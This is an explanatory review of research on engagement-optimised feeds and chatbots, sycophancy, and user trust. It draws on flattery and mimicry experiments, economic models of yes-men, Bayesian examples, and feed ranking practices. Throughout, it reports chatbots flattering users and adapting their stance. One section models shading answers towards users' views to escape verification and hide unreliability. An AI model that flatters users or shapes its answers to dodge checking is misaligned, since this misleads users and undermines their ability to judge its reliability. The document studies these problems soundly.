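# Engagement-optimised recommendation and sycophancy: whether flattering interfaces erode users' trust in the long run

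## The argument and what would have to be true

Companies that run social media feeds and AI chatbots adjust them partly by watching what users click, how often they come back, and which answers get a thumbs-up. One argument holds that this practice favours agreement and flattery, and that users stop trusting a system once they see that it only reflects their own views. Suppose a woman who hopes to open a café shows her business plan to a chatbot. The plan is weak because it assumes that one passer-by in three will come in and buy something, but the chatbot praises it as thoughtful and well researched. Pleased, she comes back most evenings for a month to ask about the menu, the loan application and the name. Then a friend shows the same chatbot a plan for a shop that would plainly lose money, and gets nearly the same praise. After a few more trials, they conclude that the chatbot praises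 every plan.

At that point it is not obvious what she has lost. She may doubt the chatbot's judgement, its honesty, or the company that made it, and she may still use it for the loan application. She may also be better off than the day before, when she believed in a plan nobody had examined. The argument about flattery and trust tends to conflate these outcomes, so its terms need careful definition.

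### Engagement, sycophancy and mirroring

Engagement means measured use of a product, such as clicks, time spent, messages sent or return visits. Engagement optimisation means choosing what a system shows or writes to raise it. In a feed, software called a recommender system picks and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how the user will react. In a chatbot, users' reactions can influence the answers through training. Developers collect people's choices between answers, train a reward model on those choices, and use the reward model's scores to train the chatbot.

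Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising a user when the facts or the situation do not warrant it. Had the café plan been good, praising it would have been accurate. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test with three conditions, all of which must hold: the user gives some cue to a belief, preference or self-image; the answer moves towards that cue; and this shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or completeness. Warmth alone does not meet these conditions. A chatbot could congratulate the café owner on her energy and still point out that one passer-by in three is far too many.

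The definition is easiest to apply when a question has a right answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. It calls the chatbot's agreement sycophantic if the user's claim is false and genuine if the claim is true. The paper counts an answer of 5 as sycophantic only if the model answers 6 to a neutral version of the question, since otherwise the model may just be unable to do the subtraction.

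A business plan has no known correct answer against which to check a chatbot's assessment. If the café owner replies to the first assessment that she already runs a stall on the same street and has counted her customers, the chatbot's answer ought to become more favourable. *BASIL* (2025), a proposal for measuring sycophancy against rational changes of belief, notes that a user's message may contain valid evidence, so changing the answer can be rational. Assessing such cases will probably always require some judgement.

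Stance adaptation and praise are different kinds of sycophancy. Stance adaptation moves the substance of an answer towards the user's view, while praise is a matter of tone. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, describe this as the difference between what a chatbot says and how it says it. If a worried user asks about driverless cars, a chatbot might drop its balanced opening position and write only about the risks, in a flat voice. Or it might compliment the user on a thoughtful concern and keep its position. The café owner got both, but a product could easily supply one without the other.

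Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found no consistent definition of sycophancy. They sort sycophantic behaviours by whether the answer favours the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or subtly, such as by leaving out a counterargument. Of the papers, 44 dealt with openly giving in to users on checkable claims and only 12 with open praise of the user's traits or work. A finding about "sycophancy" may therefore have little to do with flattery in the everyday sense.

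*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that "sycophancy" is the wrong word, since a sycophant is a person who fawns on someone important to gain an advantage, and language models have no interests to advance. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025) keep the word but agree that the behaviour comes from training data, objectives and design choices, not scheming. The wording matters because a user who discovers the flattery has to decide whom, if anyone, to blame for it.

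Mirroring is a wider category than sycophancy. It means giving users back their own views, tastes or manner, whether by design or as a result of training. A feed that shows cycling videos to a cyclist mirrors a taste without misleading anyone. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, treat sycophancy as excessive mirroring, and accept that how much reflection of a user's viewpoint counts as excessive depends on one's standards.

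### Trust and reliance

Research on automation usually treats trust as an attitude. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition from the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, in which people trust a system when they expect it to help them reach their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Researchers ask about this attitude in questionnaires because they can't observe it directly.

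The questionnaires can separate performance trust, the belief that a system is capable and reliable, from moral trust, the belief that it is honest and has integrity. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures performance trust with items such as "dependable" and "meticulous", and moral trust with items such as "truthful" and "genuine". The two could well change independently. The café owner might decide that the chatbot is insincere about plans but still excellent at spreadsheets. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly distinguishes trust in an assistant's competence from trust in its motives or its developer's, and treats the developer as a separate object of trust. A user can lose faith in a company while still liking its product, or the other way round.

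Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. One common measure is the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own first estimate towards the one they receive, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If the café owner expects 200 customers a day, the chatbot suggests 100 and she settles on 150, the weight is one half. Trust makes reliance more likely, but people can rely on a system without trusting it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust, and *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) treats "reliance without trust" as a separate case. Return visits, which companies find easiest to count, are therefore poor evidence of either trust or distrust.

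Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, express this as an equation in which the user's belief about a system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness. Belief above the actual level is over-trust, and belief below it is under-trust.

### Four claims

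With these terms the argument comes apart into four claims:

1. Companies tune their products to users' short-term reactions.
2. Those reactions reward agreement and flattery.
3. Users eventually notice.
4. Noticing lowers trust by enough to outweigh the early gain.

Each of these premises can be false while the others are true. If short-term reactions do not reward flattery, this argument gives no reason to think that optimising for them threatens trust. If users never notice the flattery, it keeps getting favourable reactions, and trust stays high only because users don't know they are being flattered. If they notice but don't mind, flattery still gets favourable reactions and trust stays high, but nobody is deceived.

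Evidence for the tuning claim would include records showing that ratings or return visits decide which version of a product reaches the public, or a company's admission to that effect. After withdrawing a GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Collecting thumbs-up ratings is not enough; the ratings have to change what the system produces. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode contrasts a system that learns to help the customer with one that learns to please the customer immediately. The claim would fail for a company that let slower measures, such as expert review or surveys some months later, overrule the quick ones. It would also matter less if quick and slow measures always agreed, though in feeds there is reason to think short-term gains can do long-term harm.

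The old idea that people reward flattery was applied to AI before the current chatbots existed. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described sycophants as people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy", a phrase that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes among its starting points. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, similarly warns on its *Societal Impacts* page that agreement may please someone now and harm their wellbeing later. Researchers could test whether users reward flattery by offering them answers that match as far as possible in length, clarity and accuracy, and differ only in how much they agree or praise. Higher ratings or more return visits for the flattering version would support the claim. Equal ratings would count against it, as would a preference that disappeared once the answers were equally well written.

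The argument depends heavily on what the flattering version is compared with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a neutral chatbot as its main comparison and, in some of its studies, adds one that challenges the user's views. A preference for flattery over challenge might only show that people dislike arguments. Stance adaptation and praise also need separate tests, because users could enjoy agreement but find compliments tiresome.

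Whether users notice is harder to predict. Sun and Wang suggest that they may, because signs of friendliness can add up until they look strategic, so that praise and a shifting stance together arouse a suspicion that neither would alone. Du and colleagues distinguish quick processing, in which people simply accept a pleasing answer, from careful processing, in which they check it against what they know. A user who only skims may never check. They also observe that flattery from a chatbot normally happens in private. In an office, colleagues see someone flattering the boss and may laugh about it. Nobody else saw the chatbot flatter the café owner, who found out only because a friend happened to have a plan too.

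Good evidence that users notice the flattery would be long-term users who complain, without prompting, that the chatbot agrees with everybody, or who can tell a flattering version from a candid one better than new users can. If people who have used a flattering chatbot for months are as likely as beginners to call it objective, that would count against the claim. "Eventually" also needs a limit, say six months or a year, because otherwise no result could show the prediction to be wrong. An experiment in which researchers tell participants about the flattery tests only what happens after noticing, which Cheng and colleagues compare to finding out that a confidant's affirmations were insincere.

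The last claim is about size, and a little arithmetic shows how demanding it is. Suppose that flattery raises every user's trust by G, compared with a candid version of the same product, and that noticing lowers a user's trust by L. If a share p of users have noticed, average trust differs from that in the candid version by

G − pL

This is negative only when p is greater than G/L. If the loss on noticing is twice the early gain, more than half of all users have to notice before average trust drops below the candid version's. If the loss is smaller than the gain, average trust stays above the candid version's even if every user notices. The model is crude, since the gain may fade even if users notice nothing and those who notice may warn others, but it shows that average trust can be higher even when a few users lose a lot of it. Studies often report quantities like G and L as an effect size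 d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

To support the claim, a study would have to find that, after months of ordinary use, people with the flattering version trust it less than similar people trust the candid one. A fall in trust within the flattering group alone would not be enough, because enthusiasm for almost any new product wears off. It would count against the claim if users of the flattering version still trusted it more, or if the two groups merely ended up with equal trust. Du and colleagues expect that exaggerated praise may tire some users until they abandon a system. If those users have left, a survey of the ones who stay will overstate trust.

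### Why lower trust can be an improvement

Even if all four claims hold, it does not follow that users are worse off for trusting less. On the evening before her friend's experiment, the café owner was over-trusting, in Mehrotra and colleagues' sense, and might have signed a lease because of it. Her disappointment moved her belief closer to the truth. In such a case, the damage comes from the earlier period of high trust, and the fall in trust ends it.

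But a user's trust can also fall too far. If she now ignores the chatbot's correct arithmetic on her loan repayments, she has gone from trusting it too much to trusting it too little. If she becomes suspicious of candid products as well, she loses their help too.

Lasting trust deserves the same scrutiny. Raees and Papangelis remark that someone may put high trust in a system that aligns with them without properly assessing its advice. Mehrotra and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it, which suggests checking whether a user's trust would change if the system got better or worse at the task. Trust in a chatbot that praises every plan probably wouldn't change, at least until users compare what it told them. Researchers who measure trust without measuring whether the system deserved it cannot tell whether the result is healthy or worrying.

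### Feeds and chatbots

Treating feeds and chatbots as the same, as the argument does, is reasonable for the claim about tuning. The difference matters for the other claims, because a feed selects other people's content, while a chatbot writes its own and can change its stated opinion to suit the reader.

A feed can reflect a user's own views back to them even when every post in it is sincere. The bias lies in how posts are selected, which users don't see, and there is no stated opinion that they might notice being reversed. The approval people get on a feed also ordinarily comes from other people rather than from the feed itself. Someone who dislikes a post can blame its author without thinking less of the feed.

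Users should find it easier to catch a chatbot adapting its stance than to catch a feed's selection. Sun and Wang point out that conversational agents lack stable internal states and can shift tone or stance quickly in response to the user. The café owner's chatbot might warn that her rent is too high and then, after one irritated reply, call the same rent reasonable, with both statements on the screen. She would also have no third party to blame, so the discovery may damage her moral trust in the chatbot, whereas she might only complain that a feed had become repetitive. Evidence that people tire of a feed is therefore weak evidence that they will come to distrust a chatbot.

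## Flatterers, mimics and yes-men: research from the 1990s on

In the 1990s, long before computers could hold a conversation, psychologists tested whether people enjoy being flattered by one. In the same decade, economists worked out why someone whose pay or reputation depends on another person's opinion might repeat that opinion back. The experiments mainly concern whether people reward flattery and how it harms the flatterer when people see through it. The economic models explain why an adviser would flatter and what a listener should conclude when the adviser keeps agreeing.

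### Flattery that people see through

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave each of them either sincere praise, generic comments, or praise they knew had nothing to do with their performance. This last group still felt better than the group given generic comments, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. They responded much as the people given sincere praise did.

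The experiment in *Silicon sycophants* had roughly 14 people per group, so it could only have detected large differences. This makes it weak evidence that sincere and insincere praise work equally well, but stronger evidence that both work better than generic feedback. Even that advantage may not hold everywhere. In a later study, *The Negative Effects of Praise and Flattery in Games* (2015), half of 42 players of a casual video game heard extra praise from a computer voice. They scored lower than the other half and rated the game no differently.

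In 1994 the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, which concerns how people recognise that someone wants something from them, rather than how they recognise empty praise. They proposed that people learn over the years, from experience and from each other, which tactics persuaders use, what those tactics do, and when they are fair. Someone who hears a sales pitch combines this knowledge with what they know about the seller and the product. A compliment may seem friendly until the customer recognises it as a tactic, at which point they may withdraw from the conversation or think worse of the seller. Friestad and Wright did not equate recognising a tactic with resisting it, though. A shopper can recognise that a compliment is a sales tactic, judge it harmless and still buy the coat because it is good.

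If they are right, how much trust a user loses on noticing flattery depends partly on whether the user can think of a motive for it. Fogg and Nass's computer had nothing to sell. A chatbot's flattery may seem just as innocent until the user thinks of the company behind it, which has an interest in subscriptions and usage. Noticing flattery can also change how a user sees earlier praise. When the café owner learns that her chatbot praises every plan, she reinterprets the past month's compliments.

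Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested flattery whose motive was obvious. According to HKUST (2010), participants read a department store's leaflet that complimented their fashion sense, then evaluated the leaflet and the store. Some had only five seconds for each answer, while others had no time limit. The hurried group rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far higher. Chan and Sengupta call the automatic reaction an implicit attitude and the considered one an explicit attitude. They conclude that the two coexist, so people who correct for flattery still keep some of the good feeling it gave them.

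In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Among those who chose at once, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later to choose. Chan and Sengupta argue that the considered judgement becomes harder to recall with time, so people rely on the automatic one. The sample was probably small. HKUST's *The Business of Emotion* describes one of the studies with a three-day delay as having 55 students, and in a sample of that size the gap between 54% and 80% amounts to about seven people's choices.

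Another study gave participants bad news about the store, such as high prices and a narrow range of clothes. This worsened their explicit attitudes towards the store but not their implicit ones. The study also found that people who had first written about one of their own good qualities, and so already felt good about themselves, showed less of the automatic liking.

These results make it harder to say what would count as "losing trust". A questionnaire that people fill in at leisure records their corrected attitude, so it would show a loss of trust after they notice flattery. Their choice of coupon is closer to a measure of reliance, and after three days it favoured the flatterer. Something similar may happen with chatbots. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that labels warning of sycophancy slightly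 lowered trust without reliably reducing the effect of the advice. However, someone who hears the same compliments every evening has many more chances to correct for them than someone who reads a flattering leaflet once, and has time to find out whether the flatterer's advice was good.

### Copied movements

People often like others who copy their posture and gestures, so mimicry, like flattery, can be a way to please them. Virtual reality lets researchers control the copying precisely. Bailenson and Yee (2005), in *Digital Chameleons*, had participants listen to a virtual character that either repeated their own head movements four seconds later or replayed those of an earlier participant. The copying character was more persuasive, and participants rated it more highly. According to *The Psychologist*, the researchers expected that "algorithmic mimics may become commonplace" in virtual reality,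 chat rooms and video games.

Whether people notice the copying depends a good deal on how it is done. *Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008) describes two experiments. In the first, a very reduced Turing test, pairs of participants tried to pick out the other human from movement along a single axis. Participants did worse than chance when the computer copied their movements, apparently because they took those movements as a sign of a human partner. In the second, a character copied participants' head movements in three dimensions. Participants noticed more often when it moved like their reflection in a mirror than when it copied them without the reversal or moved along a different axis.

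Timing also affects whether people notice mimicry. In *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, Hale and Hamilton (2016) found that 11 of 36 people noticed the copying at a delay of one second, but only 1 of 26 did at three seconds. By analogy, a chatbot that repeats a user's opinion in the next sentence may be easier to notice than one that works it into advice some paragraphs later. The analogy is limited, since the study tested copied head movements rather than opinions.

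The benefits of copying have also proved unreliable. In Hale and Hamilton's first study, participants felt slightly more rapport with the copying character but did not trust it more. When they repeated the test with 40 people, having published their methods and predictions in advance, copying had no significant effect on rapport, trust or how often people followed a character's advice in a virtual maze. *Virtual Interpersonal Touch and Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2007) reports an earlier experiment with 90 students, which used handshakes through a motorised joystick instead of head movements. Half the students received their own handshake back. None of them noticed, and overall they liked their partners no better than the other students did, although men responded more favourably than women.

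Hale and Hamilton excluded everyone who noticed the copying from their analysis. That makes sense for a study of unconscious mimicry, but the argument about flattery depends on the trust of the people who noticed. Their second study offers a hint about repetition. At the same three-second delay, 8 of 48 people noticed when they met two copying characters, compared with 1 of 26 when they met one. The rate may have risen because people had more opportunities to notice, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

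### Why an adviser would say yes

These experiments don't explain where flattery comes from, because the researchers supplied it themselves. In 1993 the economist Canice Prendergast published a theory of yes-men that doesn't depend on the boss being vain. In his model, a manager pays a worker to find something out. She has no objective way to check the result, so she compares the worker's report with her own impression and pays more if they match.

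Suppose a manager thinks a new product will sell 200 units a week, while her worker's research points to 100, and he is paid more when his report matches her view. If he doesn't know what she thinks, he should report 100, because his own estimate is also his best guess at hers. If he knows she thinks 200, he should report 200, and if he has only a hint of her opinion, he should report a number in between. Paying more for matching reports makes workers try harder but also conform more, and Prendergast showed that a firm may prefer weak incentives to keep reports honest. People who rate a chatbot's answers against their own beliefs are in much the same position as this manager.

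Prendergast's manager understands all this and allows for it when she reads a report. She loses information but is not deceived, and her trust never collapses because it was never too high. Economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann have evidence that chatbot users also discount flattery they expect. The café owner had not discounted the flattery, so she had a lot of trust to lose.

Stephen Morris described a different problem in 2001. In his model, a decision-maker thinks her adviser may be biased towards one option. An honest adviser with good evidence for that option knows that recommending it will make him look biased, and that she may then ignore him on later, more important matters. So he holds back the recommendation. If the later matters are important enough, she learns nothing from his present advice.

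If the suspected bias in Morris's model is flattery, an honest adviser has a reason to withhold deserved praise. A company worried about looking sycophantic might likewise train its chatbot to find faults in sound business plans, which would make the product look more independent but give users worse advice.

With Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's model of 2006, the pressure is back towards agreement. They considered news sources of uncertain quality that report which of two things is true, to readers who already think one of them more likely. Suppose readers give a claim an 80% chance of being true. A source that is always right will confirm the claim 80% of the time. A source that is right only 70% of the time, and reports honestly, will confirm it with probability

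0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

A confirmation is therefore about 1.3 times as likely to come from the perfect source as from the mediocre one (0.80/0.62), and a denial is only about half as likely (0.20/0.38). Readers are right to treat agreement as a sign of quality, so the mediocre source can improve its reputation by confirming the claim more often than its evidence warrants. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that this incentive weakens when readers are likely to learn the truth afterwards. Agreement earns trust in the model because readers use their existing beliefs to judge who is competent, as people mostly have to, and not because anyone enjoys agreement for its own sake.

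### When users check the answers that surprise them

Checking has a more complicated effect when answers can be bold or cautious instead of just yes or no. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that advertises its chatbot as highly reliable, for example on graduate-level mathematics. A user with a tax question does not know whether the chatbot is as reliable on tax. The company knows it is not, but wants her to believe it is, because she will leave once she is convinced otherwise. In this model, the company gains nothing from agreement itself.

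The user and the company start from a shared estimate of the truth, μ₀, with precision τ₀ (a higher precision means less uncertainty). The chatbot then sees some evidence s, which is the truth plus random error. Its honest answer is a compromise between the two:

honest answer = μ₀ + β(s − μ₀)

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the evidence is more precise. It equals β_H for a chatbot that is as reliable as advertised and β_L for the weaker one that the user may actually have. Honest answers vary around μ₀ with variance β/τ₀, and the truth varies around an honest answer with variance (1 − β)/τ₀. The reliable chatbot's honest answers therefore tend to be farther from what the user expected, and closer to the truth, than the weaker one's.

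Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it lies closer to μ₀ than the chatbot's honest answer, and exaggerated if it lies farther away. Sycophancy in this sense is stance adaptation, not compliments. When the company trains the chatbot, it sets a rule for turning honest answers into displayed ones. The user knows this rule but not whether she is using the reliable chatbot or the weaker one.

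Suppose first that the user never checks anything. Cheng and Reshidi illustrate their results with β_H = 0.97, β_L = 0.3 and τ₀ = 1. With these values, the reliable chatbot's honest answers have a standard deviation of about 0.98, and the weaker one's about 0.55. The user could therefore identify the weaker chatbot because its answers stay closer to μ₀. To prevent this, the company multiplies the weaker chatbot's deviations from μ₀ by √(0.97/0.3), or about 1.8, which gives both sets of answers the same spread.

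If the user checks a fixed share of answers, whatever they are, the company exaggerates less, because a check reveals the truth and exaggerated answers tend to lie farther from it. Some exaggeration is still always worthwhile for the company. A slight exaggeration makes the answers look more like the reliable chatbot's by an amount roughly proportional to its size, while the extra error that a check exposes grows with the square of its size and so is negligible at first. The best multiplier is about 1.19 if the user checks a quarter of all answers, and about 1.06 if she checks every one.

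Real users probably don't check like this. Many accept an answer that matches what they already thought and check one that doesn't. A check lowers a user's confidence that the weaker chatbot is reliable, even when its answer is honest, because its answers tend to be farther from the truth than the reliable chatbot's. In the example, the log odds fall by about 9.6 on average, enough to take a user from even odds that the chatbot is reliable to less than 1 in 10,000. The company therefore has a strong interest in answers that nobody checks. Moving an answer slightly towards the user's view makes a check less likely, and again adds almost no error at first.

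If caution reduces checking enough, it outweighs the pressure to look bold. Cheng and Reshidi worked out the best rule for a user who checks almost none of the answers that match her expectations and up to a quarter of those that surprise her. Under this rule, the company shades about 85% of the chatbot's assessments towards her view. It exaggerates the rest, because the rate of checking levels off among very surprising answers and caution no longer reduces it much.

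In this model, sycophancy varies by topic because the chatbot is more reliable on some topics than others. It disappears when the chatbot is nearly as good as advertised, and also when it knows almost nothing. In the second case, honest answers would barely depart from the user's view, so the company has to spread them out to hide how little the chatbot knows. Cheng and Reshidi connect this variation with a finding that language models adopt a self-described expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. The finding is consistent with the model, but language models may just be surer of elementary mathematics, which would produce the same pattern without any strategy by the company.

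A rational user also might not check in this way. If all she wants is an accurate estimate, a bold answer is less worth checking, since it is more likely to have come from the reliable chatbot. But Cheng and Reshidi show that checking surprising answers more often makes sense if the stakes rise fast enough with the surprise. For example, an employee whose boss will blame her for an error only if she departed from normal practice should look hardest at advice to depart from it.

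The paper proves that an incentive exists but gives no evidence that any company has acted on it. The user in the paper also knows exactly how the company distorts the answers, whereas the café owner didn't. Even so, the result implies that a company could stop training on thumbs-up ratings altogether and still have a reason to make its chatbot agree with people, as long as it cared about looking reliable and people mostly checked the answers that surprised them.

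### What a run of agreement should do to trust

Whether agreement ought to raise or lower a user's trust can be worked out in a simple case. Suppose a user asks an adviser a series of yes-or-no questions to which she already has tentative answers. She is right 70% of the time. An honest adviser is right 90% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The probability that an honest adviser agrees with her is therefore

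0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

A pure flatterer agrees with probability 1. An adviser who guesses at random agrees with probability 0.5, however good the user is.

She begins 80% confident that the adviser is honest, which is odds of 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each agreement multiplies these odds by the probability of agreement from an honest adviser, divided by its probability from whatever kind of adviser she suspects instead. If she suspects a flatterer, the multiplier is 0.66/1 = 0.66, and five agreements give

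4 × 0.66⁵ ≈ 4 × 0.125 ≈ 0.50

Odds of 0.50 to 1 are a probability of about 33%. If she suspects a guesser, the multiplier is 0.66/0.5 = 1.32, and the same five agreements give

4 × 1.32⁵ ≈ 4 × 4.01 ≈ 16.0

which is a probability of about 94%. Her confidence changes step by step as follows:

| Agreements so far | Confidence in honesty if she suspects a flatterer | Confidence in honesty if she suspects a guesser |
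|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 73% | 84% |
| 2 | 64% | 87% |
| 3 | 53% | 90% |
| 4 | 43% | 92% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |

The same record of agreement can build or destroy trust, depending on what the user suspects. Agreement should reassure a user who doubts the adviser's competence (performance trust), much as it does Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers, but alarm one who doubts its honesty (moral trust). A user who has only ever doubted her chatbot's competence will therefore trust it more each time it agrees with her, perhaps for a long time. She can change her mind without seeing any new answers if she starts to suspect the old ones, as the café owner did because of the friend's shop plan.

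A pure flatterer never disagrees, so a single disagreement shows that the adviser isn't one, however many agreements came before. An honest adviser disagrees with probability 0.34 and a guesser with probability 0.5. If the user suspects a guesser instead, one disagreement at the start therefore multiplies her odds that the adviser is honest by 0.34/0.5, lowering her confidence from 80% to about 73%.

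Few flatterers would always agree. Suppose the one she has in mind disagrees one time in ten, for appearance's sake. A disagreement at the start then multiplies her odds by 0.34/0.10 = 3.4 and raises her confidence from 80% to about 93%. People who take an occasional "no" as proof of independence are therefore using a test that a flatterer can easily pass with a token objection.

A user may well suspect both guessing and flattery, but not equally. Suppose she starts out 80% confident that the adviser is honest, with an 18% chance that it is guessing and a 2% chance that it is a pure flatterer. Her confidence in its honesty rises to 83% after one agreement and 84% after two, then drops back to 80% after five and 38% after ten. The first few agreements count mostly against guessing, which was her main worry. But a pure flatterer always agrees, so each agreement makes flattery more likely relative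 to honesty, and eventually even a 2% suspicion grows large. The argument about engagement and trust predicts the same rise and later fall. In this example, keeping count of the agreements is enough to produce it, without any discovery or disappointment.

Keeping count of agreements is a lot to ask of a user, and the result also depends on how good she thinks her judgement is. If she believes she is right 95% of the time, she expects an honest adviser to agree with her 86% of the time, so five agreements in a row don't seem unusual. Her confidence that the adviser is honest falls only to 65%, against 33% for the user who knows she is right 70% of the time. If she and an honest adviser have learned from the same sources, they will share some mistakes and agree more often, so agreement is weaker evidence of flattery. As Cheng and Reshidi note, Matthew Gentzkow, Michael Wong and Allen Zhang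 showed in 2025 that people who judge a source by its agreement with their own reasoning come to trust like-minded sources too much, even when that reasoning is only slightly biased.

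## Feeds ranked by engagement and the experiments that ran for longer

Long before chatbots became popular, social media companies ran experiments on millions of users to learn which ways of choosing posts brought people back. These experiments are some of the best evidence on whether companies tune products to short-term reactions, and a few ran long enough to show whether an early gain in use lasted.

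### How engagement ranking works

In *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (2018), Adam Mosseri, the head of Facebook's News Feed, explained that its ranking has four elements: the posts available to a user, the signals that describe them, predictions of how the user will react, and a score for each post. Facebook (2021) put the pool of available posts at more than 1,000 per user per day on average. According to Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021), a post the user has already seen goes back into the pool if it has since started an interesting conversation among friends.

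For each post, the software estimates the probability of several reactions. Twitter's software predicted ten kinds in April 2023, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The software then multiplies each probability p by a weight w, which reflects how much the company values that reaction, and adds the results:

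score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. The weights matter a great deal, as an invented example with two posts shows:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score with equal weights of 1 | Score if comments and shares have a weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.35 |
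| Attack on a politician | 8% | 6% | 4% | 0.18 | 0.58 |

If the company weights likes, comments and shares equally, the holiday photo comes first. If it weights comments and shares five times as heavily as likes, the attack on the politician comes first, although nothing about the user has changed.

The software records whether the user likes a post or scrolls past it, and uses that reaction to improve later predictions. Employees change the weights more slowly, by running experiments. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. It describes real scoring formulas as weighted sums of this kind, often with hundreds of extra terms, and reports that the tests used to decide whether to launch a change typically run for one to two weeks.

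Companies know that two weeks is short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a later workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, finds that platforms care most about results over a quarter or a year but run too many experiments to wait that long. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and 100,000 or more experiments a year. They therefore measure short-term reactions and use them to forecast long-term use. With that qualification, the claim about tuning is largely right for feeds.

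Ranking feeds by engagement increases use. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and years later they were still seeing about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the ranked feeds in such comparisons also use measures of quality, so the difference isn't due to engagement predictions alone. Still, if people generally grew tired of ranked feeds and left, comparisons lasting this long should have shown it.

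### From clicks to surveys

Companies have several times changed which reactions they aim for. YouTube originally recommended videos by how many clicks they received, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In March 2012, it announced in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* that time watched would become more important than clicks. It compared the old system to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it while channel surfing. YouTube says in a later history of its recommendations that views immediately dropped by 20%, but the company kept the change because it believed viewers got more value from it.

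When YouTube explained its focus on watch time, it treated longer viewing as a sign that people were happier. It later accepted that people can stay up late watching videos they regret, and began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer the surveys, so YouTube trained a model on the answers it had to predict everyone else's.

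Facebook made a similar change in 2018. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that the feed would prioritise posts that start conversations between people. Ingram, in *Zuckerberg changes Facebook's focus to be more 'meaningful'*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook at first, but thought the change would benefit users and the business in the long run. Later that month, Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had cut time on Facebook by about 5%. Mosseri had said that the new changes would take months to introduce, so most of the fall probably came from earlier ones.

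Comments were also a flawed target, because people comment on posts that make them angry. By 2021, Facebook had stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

In the newest published example, Meta (2026) surveyed randomly chosen viewers of its Reels videos, asking how well the last video matched their interests. Only 48.3% of the videos that its previous rules had identified as matching a user's interests did so by this standard. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking increased high ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ratings by 6.84% and increased total engagement by 5.2%.

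Surveys can correct for a misleading thumbnail or a wasted evening, but they don't remove the incentive to please. A rating given just after watching a video is still a short-term reaction, much like the thumbs-up ratings that developers use to train chatbots. Asking whether a video matches a person's interests is also a fairly direct reward for mirroring those interests. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. It therefore makes an exception for news and information, where it has people assess the accuracy and expertise of videos and channels, and lets their judgements overrule viewers' ratings.

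### When behaviour misstates what people want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a company that sincerely wants to make users happy can fail by inferring what they want from what they do. In its example, a guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host notices and refills the bowl, while the guest wishes the host would take it away.

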